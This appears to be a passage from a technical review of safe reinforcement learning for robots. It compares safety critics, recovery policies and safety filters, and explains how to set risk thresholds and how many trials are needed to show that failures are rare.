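| Hand over to a recovery policy at once | The recovery policy acts anyway, without a check on its own action |

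### Recovery RL

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, divide the work between two policies. The *task policy* only maximises reward, while the *recovery policy* only minimises predicted risk. At each step the task policy proposes an action $a_{\text{task}}$, and the critic's estimate determines what the robot does:

$$a = \begin{cases} a_{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q_{\text{safe}}(s, a_{\text{task}}) \le \epsilon \\ a_{\text{rec}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

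where $a_{\text{rec}}$ is the recovery policy's action and $\epsilon$ is the risk threshold.

The critic and the recovery policy train first on recorded transitions that include violations. For the navigation tasks, the researchers collected these by placing the robot at random positions and steering it into the nearest obstacle. This gives the critic examples of failure before the task policy acts. The critic and the recovery policy then keep learning alongside the task policy while the robot practises the task.

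The recovery policy comes in two versions. One is a network that learns to output the action with the lowest predicted risk. The other uses a learned model of the robot's motion to plan several steps ahead and chooses the sequence of actions with the lowest total risk.

During training, the critic learns from the actions the robot executes, so it predicts failures under the task policy and the recovery policy combined. It can therefore rate an action as safe because the recovery policy would probably rescue the robot one step later. If the recovery policy is less capable than it appeared in the critic's training data, the critic will underestimate the risk.

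### Why the program relabels actions

When the recovery policy overrides the task policy, the robot executes a different action from the one the task policy proposed. The program stores the executed action and its outcome to train the critic and the recovery policy. To train the task policy, it stores the same outcome with the proposed action.

For example, a robot in a two-step task can dash past a drop or take a detour. The detour earns nothing on the first step and a reward of 1 on the second, so with a discount factor of 0.9 it is worth 0.9. The return critic currently values the dash at 1, because dashing worked well on open floor. Near the drop, however, the filter blocks the dash and the recovery policy steps back, so the robot has too little time left to reach the goal and earns nothing.

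Without relabelling, the program records "stepped back, earned nothing". The value of stepping back falls to 0, but no record includes the dash, so the dash's value stays at 1. The task policy keeps proposing the dash, the filter keeps blocking it, and the robot never reaches the goal. With relabelling, the program records "dashed, earned nothing" instead. The value of the dash falls towards 0, and the task policy switches to the detour.

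In a simulated task where a gripper had to lift one block without toppling others, Recovery RL rarely succeeded without relabelling. It also performed much worse without pre-training on recorded violations. Freezing the critic and recovery policy after pre-training lowered performance less, and reducing the recorded data from 20,000 transitions to 1,000 made little difference.

As a side effect, relabelling can leave the task policy proposing unsafe actions. If the recovery policy had guided the robot round the drop to the goal, the program would have recorded the dash as a success, even though the dash would send the robot over the edge without the filter.

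### How well Recovery RL worked

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks, with ten random seeds each:

- two navigation tasks with obstacles and random noise in the motion;
- a maze;
- the same kind of maze seen only through camera images;
- the block-lifting task;
- a version of the block-lifting task with a second arm moving through the workspace.

Recovery RL compared its method with unconstrained soft actor-critic and five safe methods, including SQRL and a plain Lagrange multiplier method. Every method that used a safety critic started from the same recorded data.

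Their main measure is the ratio

$$\frac{\text{successes} + 1}{\text{violations} + 1}$$

counted over the whole of training. Adding 1 avoids division by zero. By this measure, Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times better than the next best method in simulation.

The ratio is a poor guide to how rare failures are. A robot with 100 successes scores 101 if it never fails and 50.5 if it fails once. A score of 10 can come from nine successes and no failures, or from about a thousand successes and 99 failures. The researchers also tuned every method to maximise this ratio.

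Recovery RL reports the separate counts of successes and violations only as curves, without numbers. Its method had about as many successes as the next best method, or more, in every task except block lifting with the moving arm. Its violations were among the fewest in every task, and any method with fewer also succeeded less often. In the original block-lifting task, the planning version had the most successes and the fewest violations, but the version without planning did much worse.

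The physical test used a da Vinci research robot, a surgical system with delicate, imprecise cable-driven arms. Using only camera images, the arm had to reach within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. Over three training runs per method, Recovery RL was generally safer and more successful than plain soft actor-critic and the Lagrange multiplier method, and its ratio of successes to violations was 3 times better. The violation counts exclude the recorded data, in which 649 of 6,000 transitions contained a violation.

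Thananjeyan and colleagues also report how often the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. In the original block-lifting task, it was in control for at least 95% of violations, so the critic usually gave a warning but the recovery policy couldn't prevent the failure. They suggest using such warnings to summon a human supervisor instead. On the da Vinci robot, the recovery policy was not in control for any of the violations. The critic had approved the task policy's action each time, so a better recovery policy would not have helped.

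Heavy discounting may explain part of this. With the discount factor of 0.55 and threshold of 0.05 used on the da Vinci robot, even an exact critic would allow an action that is certain to lead to a collision six steps later.

### Adaptive Chance-constrained Safeguards

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards*, use one policy and correct its actions directly. Their method, ACS, limits how much an action may change the risk, depending on how risky the situation already is:

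$$A(s,a) \le F\big(\alpha - V(s)\big)$$

- $V(s)$ is the predicted risk in the current state.
- $A(s,a)$ is the expected change in that risk after taking action $a$.
- $\alpha$ is the tolerated risk, 0.2 in the main experiments.
- $F$ is a concave function chosen by the designer, with $F(q) \le q$.

With the loosest choice, $F(q) = q$, an action may raise the risk by up to 0.1 when the current risk is 0.1, but must lower it by at least 0.3 when the current risk is 0.5. The robot can therefore explore while it is fairly safe and has to recover quickly when it is not.

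$V(s) + A(s,a)$ is the expected risk after the action, so the loosest version of this requirement limits that risk to at most $\alpha$. This is close to the ordinary threshold in SQRL and Recovery RL, and any other choice of $F$ is at least as strict, although Chen and colleagues present the requirement as more relaxed than a fixed limit on risk. For example, if $\alpha = 0.2$ and $F$ halves the slack when the robot is below the limit, a robot at 0.1 may only go up to 0.15. A robot at 0.5 must still get back to 0.2 in one step on average, which may be impossible if it has already lost its balance.

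The proof treats the discounted score as the probability of failure, and it assumes an accurate critic and small policy updates.

A policy trained with a Lagrange multiplier first proposes an action. The program then adjusts the action to meet the condition, lowering its predicted risk with the L-BFGS algorithm, which estimates the curvature of the risk to choose better steps. Because the policy is trained for safety, its first proposal is usually close to an acceptable action and needs few adjustments.

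In a simulation where a Kuka robot arm reached for a button near a stand-in for a person, the correction step cut the average cost per time step from 0.05 to 0.0032 and raised the return. The researchers then tested the method on two physical robots. The Kuka arm picked fruit while avoiding a moving obstacle, and a humanoid called InMoov reached for fruit without adopting an unnatural posture. The table gives the success rate and the average number of collisions over 50 episodes. The unrolling safety layer is an earlier method that also corrects actions step by step.

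| Method | Kuka: success | Kuka: collisions | InMoov: success | InMoov: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a safety term | 86% | 3.6 | 64% | 1.0 |
| Conservative Safety Critics | 42% | 1.74 | 44% | 0.62 |
| Unrolling safety layer | 56% | 0.88 | 52% | 0.48 |
| ACS | 62% | 0.24 | 50% | 0.28 |

ACS had the fewest collisions on both robots, but an average of 0.24 per episode still means about 12 collisions in 50 episodes. The paper's phrase "nearly zero-violation" fits the simulations better than the physical tests. ACS was safer than PPO but completed fewer tasks on both robots.

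### One policy or two

The main argument for using two policies is that reward and safety often conflict when a single policy must learn both. *FAITH* (2026) makes this argument for robots with many joints. Its task policy receives no safety penalty and learns only from recent runs, while the safety critic and filter learn from a replay buffer that keeps old failures. Separate training also lets a designer reuse one filter for several tasks.

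*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that leaving safety to a separate filter need not reduce the reward a robot can earn. The proof assumes a perfect filter, which replaces any action that could take the robot out of the largest region where it can stay safe forever, and leaves all other actions unchanged. The robot can therefore still carry out any safe policy. If training finds the best policy to use with the filter, the policy and filter together earn as much reward as the best policy that never fails.

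This theorem doesn't cover robots that always have some chance of failing, such as the one on the ledge, because they have no region where a perfect filter could keep them safe permanently. A filter that allows some risk has to balance that risk against reward, and the theorem doesn't show how to do this.

Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car. The first used a learned safety value and allowed some violations during training, though fewer than soft actor-critic without a filter. The second simulated each proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could stop safely. It had no violations in either task over five random seeds. With either filter, the final return was at least as high as without one. The second filter needs an accurate simulator and a robot that is safe once it stops.

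Chen and colleagues argue for a single policy because, they say, a separate recovery policy also has to be trained and tends to make the robot overly cautious. A policy that ignores safety can also keep choosing actions that the filter overrides, which makes the robot jerk back and forth near the limit (known as *chattering*).

The experiments are inconclusive. In tests by Thananjeyan and colleagues, Recovery RL did better than SQRL, which trains one policy for both aims. In Chen and colleagues' simulated button task, however, Recovery RL had an average cost of 0.44 per time step, almost as high as the 0.46 for PPO with no safety term. Much of the difference may be because Chen and colleagues ran the rival methods with their recommended settings, whereas Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned theirs for each task.

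A task policy can also learn to work with a filter without a full safety objective. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight with a filter that uses a model to predict the drone's motion. They subtracted from the reward a penalty proportional to the square of each correction the filter made. The drone violated its limits in 0.22% of training steps, compared with 83% when it trained without the filter or any penalty. When both policies were flown with the filter after training, the one that had trained with it earned a return of 214, compared with 200 for the other, and changed its commands less abruptly.

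### Removing the filter after training

A filter may be too slow for a robot's onboard computer or need information that the robot lacks outside the laboratory, so designers sometimes want to remove it after training. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) tested this in a simulated navigation task. Their filter uses a *control barrier function*, a formula for the distance to danger, to limit how fast the robot may approach an obstacle. They also tried a safety reward that penalises proposed actions the filter would change. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal without a collision in 1,000 random test environments.

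| Used during training | Tested with the filter | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | not reported | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When the filter was removed, a policy trained with the filter alone did worse than a policy trained with no protection. The safety reward fixed most of this problem, and adding the filter during training made little difference to the final policy. The gap between using both and using the reward alone grew slightly when Yang and colleagues added noise to the robot's motion, with success rates of 91.7% and 87.6%. The filter mainly helped by preventing collisions during training. A physical humanoid trained with both the filter and the reward also avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter.

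Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, found a more extreme case with three simulated robots crossing a space with four obstacles. The robots were trained using soft actor-critic with a safety filter. Once the filter was removed, they collided in 98.3% of episodes, although they all reached their goals.

The first reason they give is *action aliasing*, in which many proposed actions lead to the same corrected action. If the filter slows every fast approach to 0.5 metres per second, proposals of 1 and 2 metres per second have identical outcomes, so the return critic does not learn to rate the slower one higher. The second reason is that the filter keeps the robots away from near-collisions, so the policy never learns how to get out of one. Relabelling in Recovery RL also causes action aliasing. The task policy learns what happens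 when it proposes an action with the filter in place, which is useful only while the filter remains.

Gadipudi and colleagues therefore train the policy on the actions that the robots actually executed, using *implicit Q-learning*, a method that never estimates the value of actions missing from the data. In a second step, which they call *distillation*, they generate artificial states close to a collision, use the filter to find a safe action in each, and train the policy to imitate it. No robot has to enter these states. The table shows the share of episodes with a collision after they removed the filter. They trained every policy with three robots, and the last column shows the policies' results with 16 robots and two obstacles.

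| Training behind the filter | 3 robots | 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 98.3% | 100% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 8.0% | 100% |
| Soft actor-critic with distillation | 0% | 13.0% |
| Implicit Q-learning with distillation | 0% | 7.0% |

Distillation helped most, especially in crowds not included in training. The safety reward from CBF-RL worked less well here. With several acceleration-controlled robots, policies trained with it collided in 23% to 67% of episodes. Policies trained with the full method also flew up to five small physical drones without a filter, and in 17 of 18 flights every drone reached its goal without contact.

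Gadipudi and colleagues prove that small imitation errors don't build up in robots that control their speed directly and move without noise. Suppose the filter allows a robot to approach an obstacle at no more than $\alpha$ times its distance from the safety margin, and the policy exceeds that limit by at most $\nu$. The robot then crosses the margin by at most $\nu/\alpha$, however long it runs. With $\alpha = 2$ per second and $\nu = 0.1$ metres per second, it crosses by at most 5 cm.

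A penalty on corrections can also reduce dependence on the filter, but its size matters. In Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' drone test, removing the filter cut the return from 214 to 31 when the penalty had a weight of 1. With a weight of 10, the return stayed at 211. Every policy still violated the safety limits without the filter, partly because the figure-of-eight path was slightly larger than the permitted area. In a different task, Thumm and colleagues found that a penalty of 0.01 per intervention had no effect, while 0.1 made the robot avoid interventions at the expense of the task.

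The filters in these removal tests use known distances or a model of the robot, so their corrections are mostly right. A policy that imitates a learned safety critic would also copy the critic's errors, including allowing actions whose risk the critic underestimates.

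## Setting the threshold so that the robot still explores

A safety critic learns from failures and near-failures where danger begins. A strict limit prevents most of these events and so leaves the critic little to learn from, but a loose limit permits damage. Oh and Nguyen describe a common belief that hard limits during training also reduce the final policy's performance. They prove that a perfect filter need not do this, but a learned critic starts out far from perfect and needs data to improve.

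### How many failures a limit allows

Over 10,000 training episodes, a 3% failure limit permits 300 failures. Those failures are harmless in a simulator but could destroy a physical robot. If the robot fails in only 1 of every 10,000 episodes, the same training produces about one failure label, with a 37% chance of none. Even after one observed failure, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 1 in 1,800 and 1 in 400,000.

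Bharadhwaj and colleagues conclude that zero failures is impossible when the only safety signal is a yes-or-no failure flag and all training takes place on the task itself.

Near-failures give the critic limited information, because the flag marks a stumble as safe if the robot doesn't fall. To learn that stumbling is dangerous, the critic needs examples of stumbles that end in a fall. A graded score, like the tilt margins that Ha and colleagues used, provides information even when the robot doesn't fall, but it isn't a probability.

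### From an episode limit to a threshold

The earlier example of a 1% limit over 500 steps allows a constant risk of about 0.00002 per step. Most critics predict a discounted score instead, so the designer has to convert the figure. A constant risk $p$ per step gives a score of

$$\epsilon = \frac{\gamma p}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

| Discount factor | Threshold for 1% per episode | Threshold for 10% per episode |
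|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 |
| 0.9 | 0.0002 | 0.002 |
| 0.99 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 0.999 | 0.02 | 0.17 |

SQRL's default settings would allow a constant risk of 4.8% per step.

With a discount of 0.99, the critic must distinguish a failure probability of 0.002 from one of 0.004 to detect a policy that fails twice as often as allowed. The best-calibrated critic in Shithil and Liu's USB experiments had a calibration error of 0.07 in familiar conditions, which is 35 times the threshold of 0.002. A critic may be more precise in clearly safe states, but the amount of data limits its precision there too. Measuring a per-step risk of 0.00002 to within about half its value takes around four failures, or 200,000 steps in similar situations.

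Errors in the critic can matter even under looser limits. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022), the critic's bias prevented the program from learning safe policies when the critic's estimate also set the Lagrange multiplier. Standard corrections for biased critics didn't solve the problem. Training became stable when the multiplier was updated using the actual cost of each episode, provided its learning rate was low enough. The critic then only has to rank actions by safety, which requires much less precision.

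But if all the danger in a run comes from one step onto a staircase, that step can carry the full 1% risk, which is 500 times the per-step figure. A designer who doesn't know how the risk is distributed can't calculate the right threshold and has to try several values and count failures. Srinivasan and colleagues' navigation test showed that the threshold changes the robot's route, but it didn't show that the threshold sets the failure rate.

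In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy use data to set a different threshold, the level of uncertainty at which their filter treats a situation as unfamiliar. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that chooses a cut-off from the errors on held-out examples. Its guarantee applies to situations like those examples, so the data still has to be representative.

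### How the settings interact

The threshold interacts with the entropy bonus, the speed of the multiplier and the amount by which the critic overestimates risk.

In *SafeTAC*, Kim, Heo and Oh warn that a robot that explores too little may freeze in one place. They also object to the usual entropy bonus because it leads the policy to sample needless actions, some of them irreversible. Suppose that at every step a robot chooses between a good action and one that scores 1.0 lower and makes it fall. With a temperature of 0.1, soft actor-critic chooses the fall with probability 0.000045. This is more than twice the allowance of 0.00002, and 2.2% of 500-step runs end in a fall. With a temperature of 0.2, about 97% of runs do.

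SafeTAC instead bases the bonus on Tsallis entropy, a generalised measure of randomness that allows the best policy to avoid such actions. Kim and colleagues report almost no constraint violations in simulated navigation and on a physical wheeled robot. However, their policy is a mixture of normal distributions, which still gives every action some probability.

The speed at which the multiplier changes also needs careful tuning. *Lagrangian Methods*, a page in the OmniSafe software library's documentation, warns that a starting value or learning rate can lead to low reward if it is too high and to violations if it is too low. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) recommends a multiplier learning rate far below the policy's, and uses 0.00001, compared with 0.0003 for the safety critic. PID control still needs tuning, especially with several limits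 at once. In one such task in *LOCU* (2026), only a narrow range of PID settings kept costs reasonably steady near their limits.

Deliberate overestimation can make a strict threshold impossible to meet. In the earlier example of a cautious and a bold step, the conservative critic raised the bold step's estimate by 0.075. That is nearly 40 times a threshold of 0.002, so the filter would reject the step even if it were perfectly safe.

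*SHAPO* (2026) makes the policy update cautious instead. It computes the gradient at slightly altered policy weights, chosen to make the update pessimistic about the policy's performance. This reduced total failures and very costly episodes in simulation, and it helped safe exploration more than applying the same technique to the critic.

These settings can also reinforce one another. If a designer lowers the threshold, the multiplier rises, and predicted risk begins to outweigh the entropy bonus. The policy then settles on a few actions, and a conservative critic raises its risk estimates for actions missing from the data. The robot avoids those actions, so the overestimates persist.

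### Signs of a bad setting

| Sign | What the training records show | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | Cost and return both near zero | A limit that is too strict, or too little exploration |
| Saturated risk estimates | Almost every action scored as highly dangerous | Too much deliberate overestimation |
| Runaway multiplier | The multiplier keeps rising but violations don't fall | A limit that the robot can't meet, or a very unsafe starting policy |
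| Failures in bursts | Long safe periods, then several failures close together | An oscillating multiplier, or a critic that has lost its old failure data |

A frozen policy can look successful if the designer only checks safety. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2025) reports that policies trained with PID control on two button-pressing tasks had zero cost in ten runs of each, but never completed either task.

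When the critic saturates, the policy can't use it to find safer actions. If the critic scores every action at 0.95, no small change in the action lowers the predicted risk, and raising the multiplier doesn't help. Bethell and colleagues report that conservative critics are prone to saturation when the multiplier is high.

In EigenSafe's experiments, Jang and colleagues relied on the multiplier growing large enough to enforce the constraint, so a rising multiplier isn't always a fault. It is a warning sign when it keeps growing without affecting violations. To stop the running sum in a PID controller from growing this way, *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) replaces it with a weighted average of recent violations. The average can't grow without limit, but it returns to zero once violations stop, so the controller can sustain the penalty only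 if some violation remains.

Another remedy is to cap the penalty multiplier. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 and sets the cap at the largest value up to which the return stays above 75% of its level without a penalty. The cap was 1 in one task and 30 in two others, so a value can't simply be copied from one robot to another. The rule also doesn't ensure safety, because a task may need a multiplier above the cap to be safe.

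Some failures will cluster by chance. If the true failure rate is 3%, a block of 100 episodes has about a 1% chance of containing eight or more failures. One such block in 10,000 episodes is therefore not surprising, but several would suggest that the risk is changing during training.

### The Uncertain Safety Critic

Bethell and colleagues designed the Uncertain Safety Critic (USC) to avoid frozen policies and saturated estimates. It predicts total future cost rather than the probability of failure, and it is most conservative where its uncertainty and predicted cost are both high.

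To measure uncertainty, the program checks how strongly each sample in a training batch could shift the critic's weights:

$$u = g^\top\Big(\sum_i g_i\,g_i^\top + \delta I\Big)^{-1} g$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the critic's output with respect to its weights for a given sample, the $g_i$ are the same gradients for every sample in the batch, and $\delta I$ is a tiny term that makes the matrix invertible. If $n$ samples have the same gradient and the rest are unrelated, $u$ is about $1/n$ for each of the $n$. A sample unlike any other in the batch scores about 1, and one with 15 close matches scores about 0.06. Because $u$ compares a sample only with others in its batch, which holds 64 samples in the experiments, a situation can look unfamiliar even if the replay buffer contains many examples of it.

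The program turns this into a weight $\tilde{u} = \log(1+u)$, and doubles it if the predicted cost is above the batch average. The weight is 0.06 for the familiar sample if its cost is low, and 1.39 for the unique one if its cost is high. The critic then minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(Q_C(s,a)-y\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\tilde{u}\,\Big[z(s,a) - \log\sum_{a'} e^{z(s,a')}\Big]$$

where $y$ is the usual target, $z$ is the critic's estimate rescaled by the batch mean and standard deviation, and the actions $a'$ are random draws from the whole range. The second term raises the estimates for these alternatives relative to the recorded action. Bethell and colleagues print the bracket with the opposite sign, which would lower those estimates, but their explanation calls for the version above.

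Conservative Safety Critics draws the alternatives from the policy instead. Bethell and colleagues argue that random draws make the critic more cautious than draws from the policy, because a policy that avoids danger rarely samples dangerous actions. Their proof subtracts the logarithm of the number of draws, so with 64 draws it guarantees an advantage only if the dangerous actions score more than about four standard deviations above the safest one.

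Extra caution doesn't reduce uncertainty, so after each update the program adds a refinement step:

1. It selects the most uncertain samples in the batch.
2. For each, it finds the nearest samples in the replay buffer about which the critic is confident.
3. It averages their costs, giving closer neighbours more weight.
4. It moves the critic's estimate towards this average, with a penalty on large changes.

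For example, neighbours at distances of 0.1 and 0.3 with costs of 0 and 0.2 give a target of 0.05. This smooths the estimates without adding any evidence. If an unfamiliar state is at the edge of a drop and its known neighbours are all on firm ground, refinement will make the critic less cautious where it should be more cautious.

Bethell and colleagues presented a shorter version of the work at the AAMAS conference in May 2026. The table gives that version's average cost per training episode, with the reward in brackets.

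| Task (cost limit) | No constraint | Ordinary critic | Conservative critic | USC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 (1.0) | 1.05 (6.57) | 1.02 (6.60) | 1.03 (6.56) | 0.96 (6.55) |
| CarGoal2 (5.0) | 5.36 (8.74) | 5.65 (7.54) | 5.28 (8.65) | 5.05 (8.84) |
| CarButton1 (5.0) | 9.50 (6.20) | 5.96 (5.12) | 5.57 (5.48) | 6.01 (6.38) |
| CarButton2 (5.0) | 10.30 (7.51) | 4.04 (2.48) | 6.49 (6.45) | 6.32 (7.69) |
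| FetchReach (5.0) | 8.19 (−4.36) | 3.18 (1.98) | 3.91 (−1.53) | 3.20 (3.92) |
| HalfCheetah (0.1) | 21.82 (5.71) | 0.32 (3.19) | 2.71 (4.13) | 0.20 (3.76) |

The abstract reports about 40% fewer safety violations, but on CarButton1 the reduction of nearly 40% is relative to the agent with no constraint. The conservative critic had a lower cost than USC on that task, 5.57 against 6.01, although USC earned 16% more reward. USC's average cost exceeded the limit in four of the six tasks, narrowly in CarGoal2 and by a factor of two in HalfCheetah.

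The limit is the "maximum allowable cost per episode", and each contact with a hazard adds 0.2 to the cost in the car tasks. A limit of 5.0 therefore permits 25 contacts per episode, and USC's cost on CarButton1 corresponds to about 30 contacts. These results concern the trade-off between cost and reward and provide no evidence that failures are rare.

USC's clearest advantage is its higher success rate. Its policies succeeded in all ten test runs on each of the two button tasks, while policies trained with the conservative critic succeeded in 70% and 80% of runs. But on CarButton1, the conservative critic's policies had about half the average cost, 7.9 against 15.9. The test costs in the car tasks appear to count each contact as 1, so they aren't comparable with the limit of 5.0.

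USC also predicted more accurately how cost changes from place to place in CarGoal2, with an error of 0.10, compared with 0.58 for the ordinary critic and 1.95 for the conservative one. This supports the explanation that sharper estimates guide the policy better. Without refinement, the average cost on CarButton2 rose from 6.32 to 8.02.

### Exploring inside a pessimistic safe set

USC changes how the critic judges actions, but the robot still explores by adding noise to them. In As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, the robot deliberately seeks out the most informative experience that it can gather safely. The program learns a model of the robot's motion and keeps track of every version $f$ that is consistent with the data. It then chooses the policy that solves

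$$\max_\pi\; \text{model uncertainty along the run} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_f J_c(\pi, f) \le d$$

where $J_c$ is the expected cost of a run and $d$ is the limit. A policy counts as safe only if even the worst plausible model keeps its cost within the limit. Each run reduces the uncertainty, which rules out some of the worst models and lets more policies qualify. After a set number of episodes, the program stops seeking information and maximises reward.

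As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy used in training keeps its expected cost within the limit. The proof assumes that the designer already has at least one safe policy, that the noise is Gaussian, that the motion changes smoothly with the state and action, and that the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable. Foot impacts fit the smoothness assumption poorly. The cost must also vary gradually with the state, so it can't be a yes-or-no failure flag. The number of episodes required to guarantee a nearly optimal policy grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the run length, so doubling the run length multiplies the required episodes by at least 64.

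On a simulated pendulum, ActSafe explored for ten episodes without incurring any safety cost, whereas a version that relied on its average model broke the limit but earned a higher final reward. For larger tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the exact uncertainty calculation with disagreement among neural networks. They also allowed 200,000 warm-up steps, or 200 full episodes, without a safety requirement. After that, ActSafe violated the limit much less than earlier methods, but the limit allowed a cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode, so failures could still be far from rare.

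Safety limits can even speed up exploration. On the task of swinging up a pole on a cart, ActSafe learned enough from a million exploratory steps. OPAX, which also seeks information but has no safety limit, needed 1.25 million. ActSafe had a smaller region to search, which explains the difference according to As and colleagues.

SOOPER, from Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, drops the separate exploration phase. It starts with a cautious policy trained in simulation or on recorded data, and lets the new policy act only while

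$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q_c(s_t, a_t) < d$$

Here $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far, and $Q_c$ is a deliberately high estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy. When the condition fails, the cautious policy takes over. In simulated training runs, a takeover ends the episode and the new policy receives only the return expected from the cautious policy, so it learns to avoid takeovers if it can safely do better.

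The proof uses assumptions similar to ActSafe's and limits only the discounted cost. Suppose a fall has a cost of 1 and ends the run, the limit is 0.05, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. After 300 steps without any cost, $\gamma^t$ is 0.049, so the condition would allow a fall even if it were certain to happen.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a physical remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres to reach a goal, with delays in its steering and position measurements. Over five training runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward while average cost stayed within the limit throughout training. This is unusually direct evidence of safe learning on hardware, but it concerns only average cost. They leave limits on particular states that hold with high probability to future work.

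### Changing the limit during training

Tightening the limit over time concentrates the failures early, when the critic learns most from them. If the limit starts at 3% and halves every 1,000 episodes, it permits about 60 failures over 10,000 episodes, compared with 300 under a constant 3% limit, and half of the 60 fall in the first 1,000 episodes. This schedule suits a simulator or a padded robot. The program has to keep the early failures in its training data, because the later episodes will supply almost none.

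Conservative Safety Critics adjusts its threshold after every round based on recent failures. A Lagrange multiplier can produce a similar schedule while the limit stays fixed. In the navigation and speed-limit tasks of *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, the average multiplier peaked within three episodes and then slowly declined. *UACER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead varies the weight on disagreement between return critics during training, which schedules caution rather than a safety limit.

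On a physical robot, it makes more sense to start with behaviour that is already safe and allow more as the model improves, as ActSafe and SOOPER do. Both keep the limit itself fixed. Loosening the limit after a run of safe episodes is riskier, because the run may be due to luck.

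## Testing whether unsafe actions are rare

A run of safe episodes is weak evidence while a robot is still learning, because every update replaces the policy that produced it. To find out how often the finished robot fails, a tester has to run it separately:

1. Freeze everything that affects the robot's actions, including the policy, the critic, the filter and its threshold. Decide whether the policy takes its average action or a random draw.
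2. Define failure, fix the number of steps per episode, and fix a rule for choosing the starting states.
3. Choose the number of episodes in advance. A tester who restarts the count after every failure can make almost any robot look safe.
4. Run fresh episodes that played no part in training or tuning, and record each one as a success, a failure or incomplete.
5. Report the number of failures and the number of episodes. List training failures separately, including those in pre-training and in recorded data.

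The choice of starting states can change which safety filter appears safer. Seo and colleagues compared two filters on a simulated car, one of which also checks whether a situation is unfamiliar. Over about 10,000 starting states, the car stayed safe in 97% of runs with this check and 98% without it. From the 181 states where the car starts facing the obstacle, it stayed safe in 82% of runs with the check and 63% without it.

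Incomplete runs matter because a robot can avoid failure by freezing. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, filtered the actions of a simulated arm that lifts a block from between two others. With a critic trained on SQRL's loss, lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 reduced the share of runs in which a block fell from 28% to 22%, but raised the share of incomplete runs from 4% to 70%. With their own filter, a block fell in 20% of runs and the arm completed the rest. Each setting had only 50 runs, so the gap between 20% and 28% could easily be chance, but the 70% rate of incomplete runs is too far above the other two to be chance.

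### Figures that hide the failure rate

Many published figures are not enough to calculate what share of episodes failed. In the physical test of ACS, for instance, the Kuka arm had about 12 collisions in 50 episodes. They could have happened in 12 different episodes or all in one, so the failure rate could be anywhere from 2% to about 24%.

A per-step collision rate also doesn't show how many episodes contain a collision. *SAGE* (2026), which describes a filter for human–robot collaboration, reports 0.5 collision steps per thousand. In 500-step episodes, that would average one collision step every four episodes. Up to 25% of episodes could contain a collision if each collision lasted one step, but at most 1% could if each lasted 25 steps.

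Recovery RL uses the ratio of successes to violations, which lets extra successes offset extra failures. The average time to first failure can also hide a doubling of the failure rate. If episodes last up to 400 steps, a robot that falls at step 200 in 10% of episodes averages 380 steps, and so does a robot that falls at step 300 in 20% of episodes.

A relative improvement in safety doesn't show whether unsafe actions are rare, because it leaves out the starting rate. Gu and colleagues report a 50% improvement in safety over an earlier method in a robot air-hockey task, but halving a failure rate could mean going from 40% to 20% or from 0.2% to 0.1%.

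*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) uses a clearer pair of figures, the share of episodes with a collision and the average share of steps on which the filter overrides the policy. The second indicates how much the robot relies on its filter.

### How many trials a claim needs

A robot that fails in a share $p$ of episodes gets through $n$ independent episodes without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this probability drops to 5%:

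$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

No failures in 20 trials leaves an upper limit of about 14%, and none in 60 leaves about 5%. For larger samples, the limit is close to $3/n$. If failures do occur, the robot needs more trials to support the same claim:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Trials with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate below 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
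| Failure rate below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Failure rate below 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |

A robot must be much safer than claimed to pass such a test reliably. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, it has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. To have a 90% chance of no failures, its rate must be at most about 1 in 2,800.

Running this many trials is practical for some robots. With ten-second episodes and the 12-second resets of the Minitaur experiments, 299 trials would take just under two hours and 2,995 about 18 hours. Running them in simulation is easy. The 1,000 test episodes in *COP-Q* are enough to show a rate below 0.3% if the robot never falls.

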